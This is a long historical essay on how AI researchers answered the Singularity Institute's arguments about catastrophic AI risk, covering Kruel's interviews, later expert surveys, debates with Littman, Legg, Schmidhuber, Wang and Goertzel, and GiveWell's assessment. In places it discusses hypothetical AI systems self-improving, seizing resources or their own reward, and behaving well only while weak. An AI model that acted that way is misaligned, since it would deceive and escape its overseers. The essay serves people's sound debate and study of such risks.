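But the same wording drew thoughtful replies from others. Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, answered the earlier questions and said he had long wondered about such things and was surprised that people were not more concerned. He was not worried himself, because the problems of AI seemed so difficult and he expected people to take precautions. He still wanted designers to build ethics into robots and to understand the machines well enough to know that they would not get around it. Plaisted and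 Nilsson would probably not have engaged with the email so readily if it had been as off-putting as its critics believed.

The later questions still drew scorn. Gacs said that the one about self-improvement presupposed "a particular sci-fi scenario" he did not believe in. Other replies to the later version were more considered than Hayes's or Bentley's, and Korb called research on the risks "the key issue in the ethics of AI". But the later group also included more people from the AGI community, who were likely to take the subject seriously however Kruel phrased it. He would have had to assign the two versions at random among similar people to learn how much the wording mattered.

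Kruel also wanted to spread the idea. He told a reader that if he wrote to everyone, they would at least have heard of the risks and might think twice if they noticed something dramatic. According to Kruel, one professor told him the subject was important and said he would now do research on it. That may have been worthwhile, but a questionnaire designed partly to alert people is a poor way to find out what they already knew.

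The institute's supporters were sometimes inconsistent about whose opinion counted. After the first post, a commenter discounted Hayes and the others as experts on narrow AI who had no special authority on AGI. After the second, another praised Nilsson's "sanity level" and took his answers as a warm endorsement from a respected figure. Someone pointed out that Nilsson was treated differently simply because he agreed with the institute. By the first commenter's reasoning, Nilsson's work on narrow AI gave his concerns no more authority than Hayes's reassurances.

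The interviews were also useful to the other side. The Icelandic research institute IIIM publicised the answers Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird gave Kruel, and wrote in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that the interview had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI". The AAAI panel had recommended this kind of reassurance two years before Kruel began.

### Later surveys

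Later surveys of researchers were larger, and the number of people invited is known. Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached 550 people between 2012 and 2014, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, compared with around 7 per cent among people in ordinary technical research. In a 2016–2017 survey of 1,634 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, the figure for an extremely catastrophic outcome was 5 per cent, according to the same post.

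Seven per cent is far above the answers that Rohrer, Finin, Hayes and Cohen gave. The difference might be because researchers' views were already changing, because Kruel happened to reach unusually sceptical people, or because "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. The gap between the speculative and the technical fields resembles the division in Kruel's timelines. In both cases, the people who had chosen to think about advanced AI thought its effects were closer or more dangerous than the rest of the field did.

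In the summer of 2022 another survey went to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning the year before. Of the 738 who responded (17 per cent), 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. With such a low response rate, people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to take part, but these researchers came from the main conferences, where the institute had published nothing before 2014.

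Grace and colleagues put similar questions to an even larger group in late 2023 and received 2,778 responses. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. This variation suggests that the LessWrong critics were right to care about Kruel's wording, though they could not show how much it had affected his results.

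Someone can estimate the probability of extinction without knowing the arguments. A commenter on Kruel's second post thought that the respondents, apart from Nilsson, seemed unfamiliar with the most serious risk, which Omohundro had described in *The Basic AI Drives*. That risk is essentially step 4, the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a use for more resources. Hayes's harmless scholar illustrates the commenter's complaint well.

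Severin Field asked about this directly in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's idea, although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some who had not heard the term may still have known the idea. But most did not recognise the term even after a decade in which safety became a regular conference subject. Probably few of their predecessors knew the argument in 2011, when it appeared mainly in the AGI community's proceedings and on the institute's website.

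The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make researchers more worried, or unworried researchers may see no reason to learn them.

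## Researchers who replied at length

Most of the people in Kruel's group posts gave him a number and a sentence or two, but a few researchers replied at length. Kruel interviewed Michael Littman, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber separately for his series. Pei Wang debated Muehlhauser in writing for two weeks, and Ben Goertzel wrote an essay against the institute's main claim. Their replies show where the disagreement lay and how much of it came from using the same words for different things.

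### Michael Littman

Littman was a successful mainstream academic who had worked in AI for nearly 25 years, mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. His group sometimes used robots to demonstrate its programs to the public, and somebody always asked afterwards whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He told Kruel that the question ended all useful discussion.

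Littman gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, 50 per cent by 2062 and 90 per cent by 2112. When a LessWrong reader remarked on how much probability he had put into the 12 years between the first two dates, he explained that the first was mostly a joke. It came from his work on a graph about 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether a list of logical conditions on *n* true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps, but over the decades researchers had found methods that take about *c*^*n* steps, with smaller and smaller values of *c*. Littman had once plotted *c* against time, and the line dropped below 1 in 2050, when a problem that most computer scientists consider intractable would become easy. He did not believe that anyone could predict the future from such a graph, and extrapolation later became his main complaint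 about people who worried about AI.

He put the chance of extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a quantity as small as you like. If society collapsed, he thought, it would be because people were being stupid. He didn't think anyone could make an AI provably friendly, since even humans aren't provably friendly to one another. He also put the chance of rapid self-improvement within hours or days at "epsilon", and within five years at 1 per cent. He argued that intelligence grows by experimenting with the world and seeing what works, and can't be "turbocharged by introspection". A model of the world is excellent for proposing solutions, he said, but the only way to find out whether they are any good is to test them in the real world.

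This is a strong objection to step 2 of the institute's argument because it specifies what would slow the machine down. Some LessWrong readers found it hard to accept. One said it seemed straightforward for a human-level AI to become superhuman, since it would have its own blueprint, more memory and computing power than a person, and direct access to its code.

Another reader defended Littman, arguing that learning programs are full of settings that somebody chose because they happened to work. The blueprint might contain a note that a certain threshold must be 0.782, because at higher values the machine no longer recognises humans as intelligent, and at lower ones it thinks rocks are intelligent and just want to stay still. Introspection would not produce a better number, so someone would have to try alternatives, perhaps raising the machine from infancy each time. A third reader agreed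 that a machine could easily drive itself insane by adjusting such settings, but still thought 1 per cent far too low.

The best answer was that the machine could test altered copies of itself in simulated worlds, for example by having them play the puzzle game Portal. A copy that learned faster than the original in many different simulations would probably also do better outside them. Littman had already said that simulations cannot settle such questions, but I think whether they can depends on what the machine is trying to improve. A machine testing a drug has to wait for patients to recover, but it can compare two learning algorithms by running both on a computer, as AI researchers do every day. That comparison is an experiment in Littman's sense, and faster hardware speeds it up. His objection therefore applies much more to how quickly a machine could master medicine than to how quickly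 it could get better at designing AI.

Littman and his readers also meant different things by intelligence. Littman meant everything that makes up the human mind, "layer upon layer of interacting subsystems", most of them hard to build. One reader answered that a dangerous machine would only have to be good at physics and engineering. It would not need to talk, let alone copy the accidental features of the human mind. Computers had learned to play chess without human-level intelligence as Littman understood it, and they might be able to destroy the world without it too. On risk, Littman seems to have been answering the people who asked about Skynet, and nothing in the interview suggests that he knew the institute's argument about indifference.

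### Littman's later statements

By 2015 Littman certainly knew a version of it. After an open letter on AI led to alarming headlines that January, he responded to both the letter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*. He divided Bostrom's story into three parts: computers get steadily better, an intelligence explosion follows, and a single superintelligence outcompetes humanity. He accepted the first part, wrote that the second "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence", and called the third "a philosophical romp".

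That is a much stronger claim than the 1 per cent he had given Kruel, and he offered new reasons for it. The cost of making faster chips rises exponentially, and physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. Most of the problems we associate with human intelligence belong to a class called NP-complete, for which nobody has a method that stays fast as the problems grow. He said people get by because they "cheat" by building a rough model of whatever interests them and reasoning about that. Even a very fast computer could not accurately simulate reality faster than it happens.

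These reasons are weaker than the one he gave in 2011. Littman derived the intelligence explosion from Moore's law, the steady growth in computer speed, whereas Good and the institute had derived it from machines that design better machines. His point about cheating also counts against him, because if humans manage with rough models, a machine needs only better rough models to outdo them, and NP-completeness doesn't rule those out. Still, this counts as an answer, because Littman had by then read a book-length version of the case, picked out the step he rejected and argued against it in public.

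Two years later, Littman explained his views to the blogger jefftk, who was trying to assess the risk from superintelligence. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017) reports that he expected human-level AI eventually but thought it was many conceptual breakthroughs away. Deep learning had impressed him less since he began working with it, because results often depended on getting a set of parameters into just the right range. He thought too much was still unknown for anyone to do productive work on superintelligence yet.

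He also worried that people in AI safety were drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but not tested against the world. He said that people who can't tell whether they are making progress probably aren't. He named MIRI's work as an example of this approach, though he didn't want to single it out. In a follow-up email, he wrote that it was a mistake to treat intelligence like a physical quantity, such as energy or temperature, and to ask what happens when a lot of it gathers in one place.

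I think this is his best objection because it goes beyond step 2. The institute constantly refers to more and less intelligence in its argument, and it isn't obvious that one scale runs from mice through people to machines. Its supporters could drop the scale and discuss only what a machine can do, as the reader who brought up physics and engineering had. They would then have to argue separately that a machine could have each dangerous ability.

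Littman's conclusions have hardly changed since. In September 2025, shortly after Brown University made him its first associate provost for AI, he was a guest on the podcast of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs". He added that AI was neither magic nor an evil spirit. This would reassure somebody afraid that a program might develop a will of its own, but the Singularity Institute had been worried about a program that does exactly what its code specifies when the code is subtly wrong. Much of Littman's research over the years has been on a related problem, making it easier for people to tell machines what they want. In 2017 he said that specifying what people care about was a great research problem, but he didn't expect the results to help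 with machines that nobody could yet describe.

### Shane Legg

Legg agreed with the institute about almost everything except what to do about the risk from AI. He gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Asked how likely humanity was to die out within about a year of its arrival, he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought awareness of the risk was too low and wanted much more money spent on addressing it.

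He was less sure about self-improvement. He expected the people who built a human-level machine to scale it up themselves, after which it might keep improving without them. This further improvement could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

Legg disagreed with the institute mainly over whether safety could come first, which he called "a chicken and egg issue". Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level machine would work, so he didn't see how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but that an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until people had a concrete understanding of AGI. A LessWrong reader answered that understanding a machine is different from building it, and that researchers could define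 a range of possible designs, verify that the range is safe and only then start to explore it. That order would be preferable, but it assumes that the eventual design falls within the range, and Legg's complaint was that nobody knew enough to define one.

Legg and the institute meant much the same thing by "intelligence" and "risk". He had worked with Marcus Hutter on theoretical models of very intelligent machines and completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. The thesis won him $10,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize.

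He also wrote about the institute's strategy in a 2009 blog post. As he understood it from outside, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that". He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

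Legg then co-founded DeepMind, which later became part of Google and is one of the largest AI laboratories. The podcaster Patel introduces him as the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. Legg is therefore a prominent exception to the claim that nobody in the field listened to the institute, though he listened early and from within the AGI community. He took the danger seriously while doing what the institute most feared, working to build AGI before the theory was ready.

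Legg's experience also supports the institute's impression of other researchers. He told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". In 2011 he predicted that the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until progress made researchers expect such machines within their own lifetimes. Selman later gave a very similar explanation of why his colleagues changed their minds. Legg was not looking forward to that shift, because he feared that companies and governments might then start to panic in secret and race one another.

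### Jürgen Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber was much more established in 2011. He was known for his work on neural networks at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and his team won official computer-vision contests that year, according to CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*. He had also wanted since his teens to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He thus belonged to both academic AI and the AGI community.

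Kruel published *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* in June 2011. Schmidhuber named no year for human-level AI, and he rated the chance of extinction only for the near term, as "Low for the next few months". But he thought rapid self-improvement, within hours or days, was quite likely in the next few decades, mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there".

He meant above all the Gödel machine, the design that the institute had recommended to computer scientists in 2010. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would serve a formal goal better, and a rewrite may also improve the search for proofs. For its first program Schmidhuber suggested an algorithm of Hutter's. If the fastest method that provably solves a problem takes *t*(*x*) steps on an input *x*, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about

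(1 + ε) · *t*(*x*) + *c*

steps, where ε can be as small as you like and *c* depends on the kind of problem but not on the input. For a big enough input *c* hardly matters, so in theory the algorithm is nearly as fast as the best method there is. In practice *c* can be absurdly large. A LessWrong reader noted that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte leads to numbers like 2 to the power of a million, and then it makes no difference whether one counts in seconds or in ages of the universe. Schmidhuber knew this perfectly well. He joked that the constant was the only reason not to give up computer science research, since many real problems are too small for it to be negligible.

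Schmidhuber agreed that people could give the Gödel machine any goal they liked, which makes it almost a design for the kind of AI the institute feared. He concluded that all attempts to make sure there are only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published the code for a practical self-improving machine, many users would give it many different goals, often in conflict with those of humans. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which machines multiplied, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

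So Schmidhuber accepted steps 2 and 3 but attacked the institute's remedy. He argued that solving the theory of Friendly AI would not help much if anybody could download the unfriendly kind. The first LessWrong commenter (jimrandomh, going by the order of names in XiXiDu's post) agreed with the forecast and was shocked at how calmly Schmidhuber had put it. The commenter replied that if publishing the recipe would be that dangerous, whoever finds it should not publish it, and suspected that withholding it was literally unthinkable for an academic. The reply is fair, though it only works if everyone who finds the recipe keeps quiet.

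Another reader noticed a tension in Schmidhuber's position. If a machine can become vastly superhuman within days, the first one might take over before it has competitors, and then only its goals would matter. Someone else pointed out that the world is big and that a program without a body could run into many practical problems. The institute's hope that one carefully designed machine could decide the outcome also depends on how quickly a machine could become superhuman.

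Schmidhuber and the institute both thought of intelligence as the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is, so they understood each other's terms well enough. They differed on ethics. The institute regarded a future in which machines replace people as a catastrophe to prevent, while Schmidhuber described it as natural selection.

Schmidhuber doesn't mention any contact with the institute in the interview. He must at least have had a chance to come across it, because his chapter on the Gödel machine appeared alongside one by Yudkowsky in a book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited. Carl Shulman of the institute commented that Schmidhuber's bold remarks at least helped readers to weigh his claims. Shulman also recalled a survey at an AGI conference in which the predicted dates clustered within the respondents' own careers, with far fewer after that. He suspected that people who work on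 AGI tend to think their own approach has a good chance of working, and that if it fails, nobody else's will work.

Kruel added paraphrases of four replies from researchers who did not want to be named. One, who already knew about the institute, considered its people well-meaning, thoughtful and highly intelligent, but naive about the nature of human thinking. Another thought that some people held stronger opinions than current knowledge justified. The third mainly feared that people would lose their mental abilities by relying on AI, as they had stopped reading maps because of GPS. The last took the risks seriously in principle but thought many of the frightening claims were unfounded.

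The first of these is a rare example of a researcher who knew the institute, rejected its views and withheld his name. His reason, at least in Kruel's paraphrase, is too brief to count as an answer. But his case shows that some of the researchers who stayed silent were well aware of the institute's work.

### Pei Wang

Wang taught at Temple University and edited the AGI community's journal. In April 2012 he and Muehlhauser exchanged the messages that make up Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. They began from several points of agreement, including that AGI was likely this century and might threaten humanity's existence, though Wang said this depended on what one meant by AGI. Muehlhauser then asked whether he would support speeding up safety research and slowing down research on making AI more capable. Wang said the idea was wrong, for four reasons:

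- It rested on a speculative idea of what AGI would be like. Most AGI researchers did not share the institute's definition, and he believed that nobody would ever build that kind of AGI.
- Only actual AI research could show which kind was possible. Banning research because of imaginary risks would harm humanity as much as risky research.
- A friendly AI would come mainly from proper education. Nobody can design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.
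- Yudkowsky's approach to Friendly AI had serious conceptual and theoretical problems, and most AGI researchers did not accept it.

All four rested on Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system never has enough knowledge or time to work out the best action, so it settles for the best it can find. It also uses experience to derive new goals from old ones, and these need not follow logically from the goals its designers gave it and may even come to dominate. This is his strongest objection, because it makes step 5 look like the wrong task. Wang said that a machine that can't change its goals isn't intelligent, and there is little point in perfecting a machine's initial goals if it will not keep them.

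Muehlhauser replied that the institute's definition of intelligence was broader than Wang's and included it. He and Salamon meant the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve one's goals, which a successful adaptive system would surely have. His best answer distinguished an AGI's final goals from its instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means to something else. The instrumental goals would change with experience, but the AGI would have a reason to protect its final goals, as Bostrom had argued, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish Super Mario Bros within half an hour, one can be fairly confident that it will finish in time, even without being able to predict its moves.

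I don't think this quite meets the objection. Bostrom's reasoning applies to a machine that has final goals, can tell them apart from its other goals, and can foresee what might change them. Wang denied that an adaptive system would work this way. Muehlhauser's broad definition covers Wang's machines only if they behave as if they were pursuing fixed goals efficiently, which was the point in dispute. Muehlhauser and Wang were using one word for two different kinds of machine, and they noticed this but didn't resolve it. A reader commented on the "huge rift" between the two sides' conceptions of AGI. It seems obvious to someone trying to imitate the brain that a machine will start out like a child.

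Wang and the Singularity Institute were closer on risk, but his position was awkward. He granted that even good education could not guarantee safety, and that a machine with the right goals could still do damage out of ignorance. One reader argued that children routinely grow up to be awful people, so if making an AGI is like raising a child with superhuman abilities, it sounds deeply irresponsible to try. By this reasoning, Wang had a good argument against spending money on designing a safe AI, but none against slowing down. Someone objected that most children turn out average and that people aren't usually afraid of the very clever. Another reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

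Wang replied that nobody had the evidence to ask other people to slow down their research. He also thought that people would learn to educate AGIs by working with "baby AGIs", and that they would have to know how to build an AGI before they could know how to make one safe. Muehlhauser answered that most of the open problems on his list did not depend on the machine's design. For example, people would have to find out what humans want before they could tell an AGI to do it, and philosophers could start on that question at once.

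Wang also explained his colleagues' silence. The AGI community had ignored the Friendly AI approach, he wrote, "not because it is indisputable, but because people have not bothered to criticize it". If he was right, the researchers best placed to judge the institute's work knew about it and thought it mistaken, but did not consider the mistakes worth writing up. He exaggerated somewhat, because Hibbard and Goertzel had both criticised the approach in public. He could also speak only for the AGI community, which was much more likely than the rest of AI to have heard of the institute.

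Even he had not studied the arguments closely. He couldn't get access to Bostrom's paper and had to guess at its assumptions, and he didn't have time to review in detail another paper that Muehlhauser recommended. He still answered much of the case, but his answers were partly based on what he assumed the arguments were.

In a later comment, someone from the institute was dismayed that Wang thought so poorly of its arguments and saw nothing constructive in its work. The commenter concluded that the institute would have to communicate better if it wanted the AGI community's support, or else try to persuade students, who had less to lose by deciding that AI research was dangerous. Another reader suggested first considering the simpler possibility that the argument was bad. Others complained about the jargon in Muehlhauser's messages, especially his quoting Yudkowsky's "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!"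 to a professor who had just said that the approach was unsound.

One commenter in the thread asked whether physicists would have listened if Yudkowsky had set up an organisation to warn about particle accelerators. Another replied that physicists had considered that danger carefully and found more than enough airtight reasons to dismiss it. By Wang's account, AGI researchers had skipped this step.

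### Ben Goertzel

Goertzel had criticised the institute at greater length in 2010, after he posted about his current AGI project on his blog and supporters of the institute's views filled the comments. They told him that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel was still an adviser to the institute, which had given OpenCog some of its first funding, and he praised its conferences warmly. He then wrote an essay to refute what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the involuntary end of the human race. The futurist think tank IEET carried the essay on its website.

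He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear logical argument for this, so he put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
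3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast rise in its intelligence, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and seem robust enough. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on the fourth claim, which he thought would depend on features of AGI that people could discover only by experimenting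 with early versions.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof is about mathematical objects, while a real computer obeys the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He also thought "safety" was too vague to turn into a formula, and that people understand one another's values mostly by living together. He considered his own GOLEM design closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it would have needed far too much computing power. He suspected that any system able to think well with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

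He proposed building artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. He thought that once there was a solid theory, humanity could decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, stop, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He was much more worried about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also saw harm in delay, because many people die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure.

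His strongest objection concerns the burden of proof. The institute was telling a whole research field that success would kill everyone, and showing that such an outcome is possible does not show that it is likely. He was right to demand an argument for that claim. That such a well-disposed insider had to assemble the argument himself suggests the institute had not presented its case well.

The best answer to Goertzel is that his experiments can only produce a trustworthy theory if a machine that behaves well as a toddler also behaves well when it is grown up. The institute had argued that a machine might behave well only while it was weak. Goertzel would presumably reply that a toddler is too simple to deceive anyone and that there would be many stages in between, so the disagreement again depends on how fast the machine would develop. A LessWrong reader also thought that Goertzel had misread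 the second claim. In the reader's view, the worry was mainly that programmers would underestimate how hard it was to put roughly human values into a machine, and less that those values would drift afterwards. Human values may well be robust in humans, but that would not help if the machine never acquired them.

Goertzel and the institute meant the same thing by risk and roughly the same thing by AGI. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and said he certainly did not want that. They disagreed about probabilities and about whether theory or experiment should come first. The disagreement continued in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), which discusses whether almost any goal would lead a machine to seek resources. Muehlhauser again relied on Bostrom's paper and asked Goertzel which parts did not persuade him. One reader was baffled that Goertzel could call it "almost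 obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, yet not see why anyone found his project alarming.

### Who replied

Muehlhauser also debated Hibbard that spring in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), which brings the number of researchers who replied at length to six.

| Researcher | Position | Group | What prompted the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
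| Littman | Computer science professor | Academic AI | Kruel's email |
| Schmidhuber | Scientific director of IDSIA | Both | Kruel's email |
| Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | AGI community | Kruel's email |
| Wang | Temple University, editor of the AGI journal | AGI community | Muehlhauser's invitation |
| Goertzel | Head of an AGI company, founder of the AGI conferences | AGI community | Comments and emails from readers |
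| Hibbard | Emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin | Close to the AGI community | Muehlhauser's invitation |

Only Littman and Schmidhuber belonged to academic AI, and Schmidhuber was not typical of the field. Wang and Hibbard had university posts, but they wrote about general intelligence for the small audience interested in it.

The four AGI researchers all knew the institute. The two academic AI researchers answered questions that did not mention it, and neither brought it up. Littman made his first detailed public argument against the idea in 2015 and addressed it to Bostrom.

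## GiveWell's use of the silence as evidence, 2011–2012

By 2011 few researchers had responded publicly to the institute, so its donors had little expert opinion to go on, and some asked GiveWell for its view. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, and they had concentrated on fields such as international aid. Nobody could measure the institute's effect on the risk of a catastrophe as they could the results of an aid programme. But many of the institute's supporters, like GiveWell, thought hard about how to do the most good with money, and they kept asking.

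In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI brought enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He doubted that the institute was a good place to give, but he felt unqualified to judge its ideas. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, he explained that he had therefore treated the lack of support from people with relevant expertise as the most important fact about the institute. He had inferred that there were probably strong arguments against it, even if he did not know them.

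### The interview of February 2011

The institute's representatives told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money, so he asked what GiveWell should tell people who already gave. He accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI threatened humanity's existence. He intuitively felt that their particular work would not help, but he gave this little weight because he knew so little about AI. He looked instead at the people he thought "ought to know better".

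The more famous of these people mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments. The ones he personally knew disagreed with the institute for similar reasons to his. Many impressive people had loose connections with it, such as speaking at the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to achieve that mission.

The famous people were silent, but Karnofsky's acquaintances had an opinion and could explain it, which is better evidence than silence. However, he did not name them and could only consult people he happened to know.

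Karnofsky also noted that he had seen few decisive rebuttals of the institute's arguments, and suggested that this might be because the people best placed to answer them were more or less ignoring the institute. But people who ignore an argument won't endorse it either, and Karnofsky still counted the lack of endorsements against the institute. That makes sense only if the experts had looked at the arguments long enough to judge them before they stopped paying attention.

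Jasen Murray and his colleagues answered that Karnofsky might not know about everyone who endorsed them. They named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They also mentioned, as smaller signs of approval, that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community and might soon hire another. They were trying to publish in academic journals and win more prestigious affiliations, partly to prove themselves.

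Karnofsky wanted to see achievements as well as names. He questioned the relevance of the institute's publications, which he described as philosophy, and he listed patents and commercial products among the things it lacked. Murray and his colleagues were less sure about patents and products. They wanted somebody to build Friendly AI before anybody built unfriendly AI, so releasing knowledge that helped people build AGI in general could be dangerous and work against their mission. Karnofsky suggested applying their insights to something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, but they broadly disagreed.

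This worry follows from the institute's argument, but it makes the institute hard to assess, because a donor cannot tell a group that is hiding a discovery from one that has discovered nothing. Murray and his colleagues did not ask Karnofsky to take hidden results on trust, and they said it was fair for an outsider to wait for visible ones.

Some supporters thought that none of this mattered because the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", a term from the institute's own circle for being persuaded to hand over money by a promise so large that it is hard to dismiss. The institute's representatives agreed with him, so they had to show that their project had a reasonable chance of success. A donor who knew little about AI could hardly judge that without help from people who knew more.

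### Tallinn's search and Looks's praise

The institute's best evidence was Tallinn's search for a rebuttal. Its representatives said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual answer to its ideas, had found no one, and had become a donor. Karnofsky said he might change his mind if he talked to Tallinn.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of their telephone conversation that May, along with the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. Tallinn said he knew little of the institute's research. He valued the institute mainly for pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, since the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it. When Karnofsky said he saw few technical credentials, Tallinn vouched for the team as very intelligent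 and immersed in the right problems. Tallinn had been programming for most of his life but was not an AI researcher.

If developers were often unaware of the problem, his search is weaker evidence than the institute hoped, because people seldom think of their best objection in the conversation where they first hear an argument. The institute also didn't name the people he had asked, so no one else could ask them again after they had had time to think.

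In their emails, Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, described a program that had become extremely good at prediction without ever rewriting itself, and that only reported the likely consequences of different actions. Tallinn's days of searching had evidently not turned up this objection, and he thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". The next day he answered, perhaps correctly, that somebody could easily attach a second program that kept asking the first how to reach some goal and then carried out the advice.

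Amodei raised a different doubt when Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb. He replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look nothing like what they imagined, so trying to defuse it could set it off. He also thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. This considered objection became public only because he happened to be on a call that Karnofsky wrote up. Others could have made similar objections in conversations that nobody recorded.

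Tallinn also cited an endorsement from Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google. He quoted Looks as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" If Tallinn quoted him correctly, Looks had endorsed Yudkowsky in public, which Karnofsky complained that experts would not do. But the remark does not show which of Yudkowsky's claims Looks accepted. Looks was also not a typical AI researcher, because he worked on AGI at a company whose AGI team had just hired a friend of the institute's community.

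A later dispute shows why such second-hand reports should be read with caution. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Marcus Hutter had realised, after discussions with the institute, that AIXI, his theoretical AI design, would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. A LessWrong member then reported that Hutter denied ever saying so.

### The endorsement argument of 2012

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. One of his complaints was a "lack of impressive endorsements". He argued that a claim with such enormous implications should have won more impressive support if the institute had made its case well. Kruel and Amodei were among those who had commented on a draft of the post.

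Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil. He had found no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and he thought their talks at the Summit showed that they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the institute for the sake of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. He did not discuss Tallinn or Looks as endorsers.

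Karnofsky also thought that the institute published little for the size of its staff, and that its core staff seemed more focused on work such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. His most serious charge was that when they failed to persuade people, they often concluded that those people were less rational instead of sharpening or re-examining their own arguments.

Yudkowsky's 2009 exchange with Hanson fits this description fairly well, since Yudkowsky attributed academics' disagreement to snap judgements and bad incentives. Such an explanation can be true, but it works equally well whether the rejected argument is good or bad, so someone who relies on it will never learn from rejection.

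After reading the draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In his full reply, Muehlhauser accepted that the institute generally lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. It had three celebrity endorsements on its new donations page. He was prouder of the passage on Friendly AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook, and he said the textbook ignored the much larger field of machine ethics.

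Muehlhauser explained the disconnect between the institute's goals and its activities by saying that it had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and interested people to form a research team. He still thought its staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

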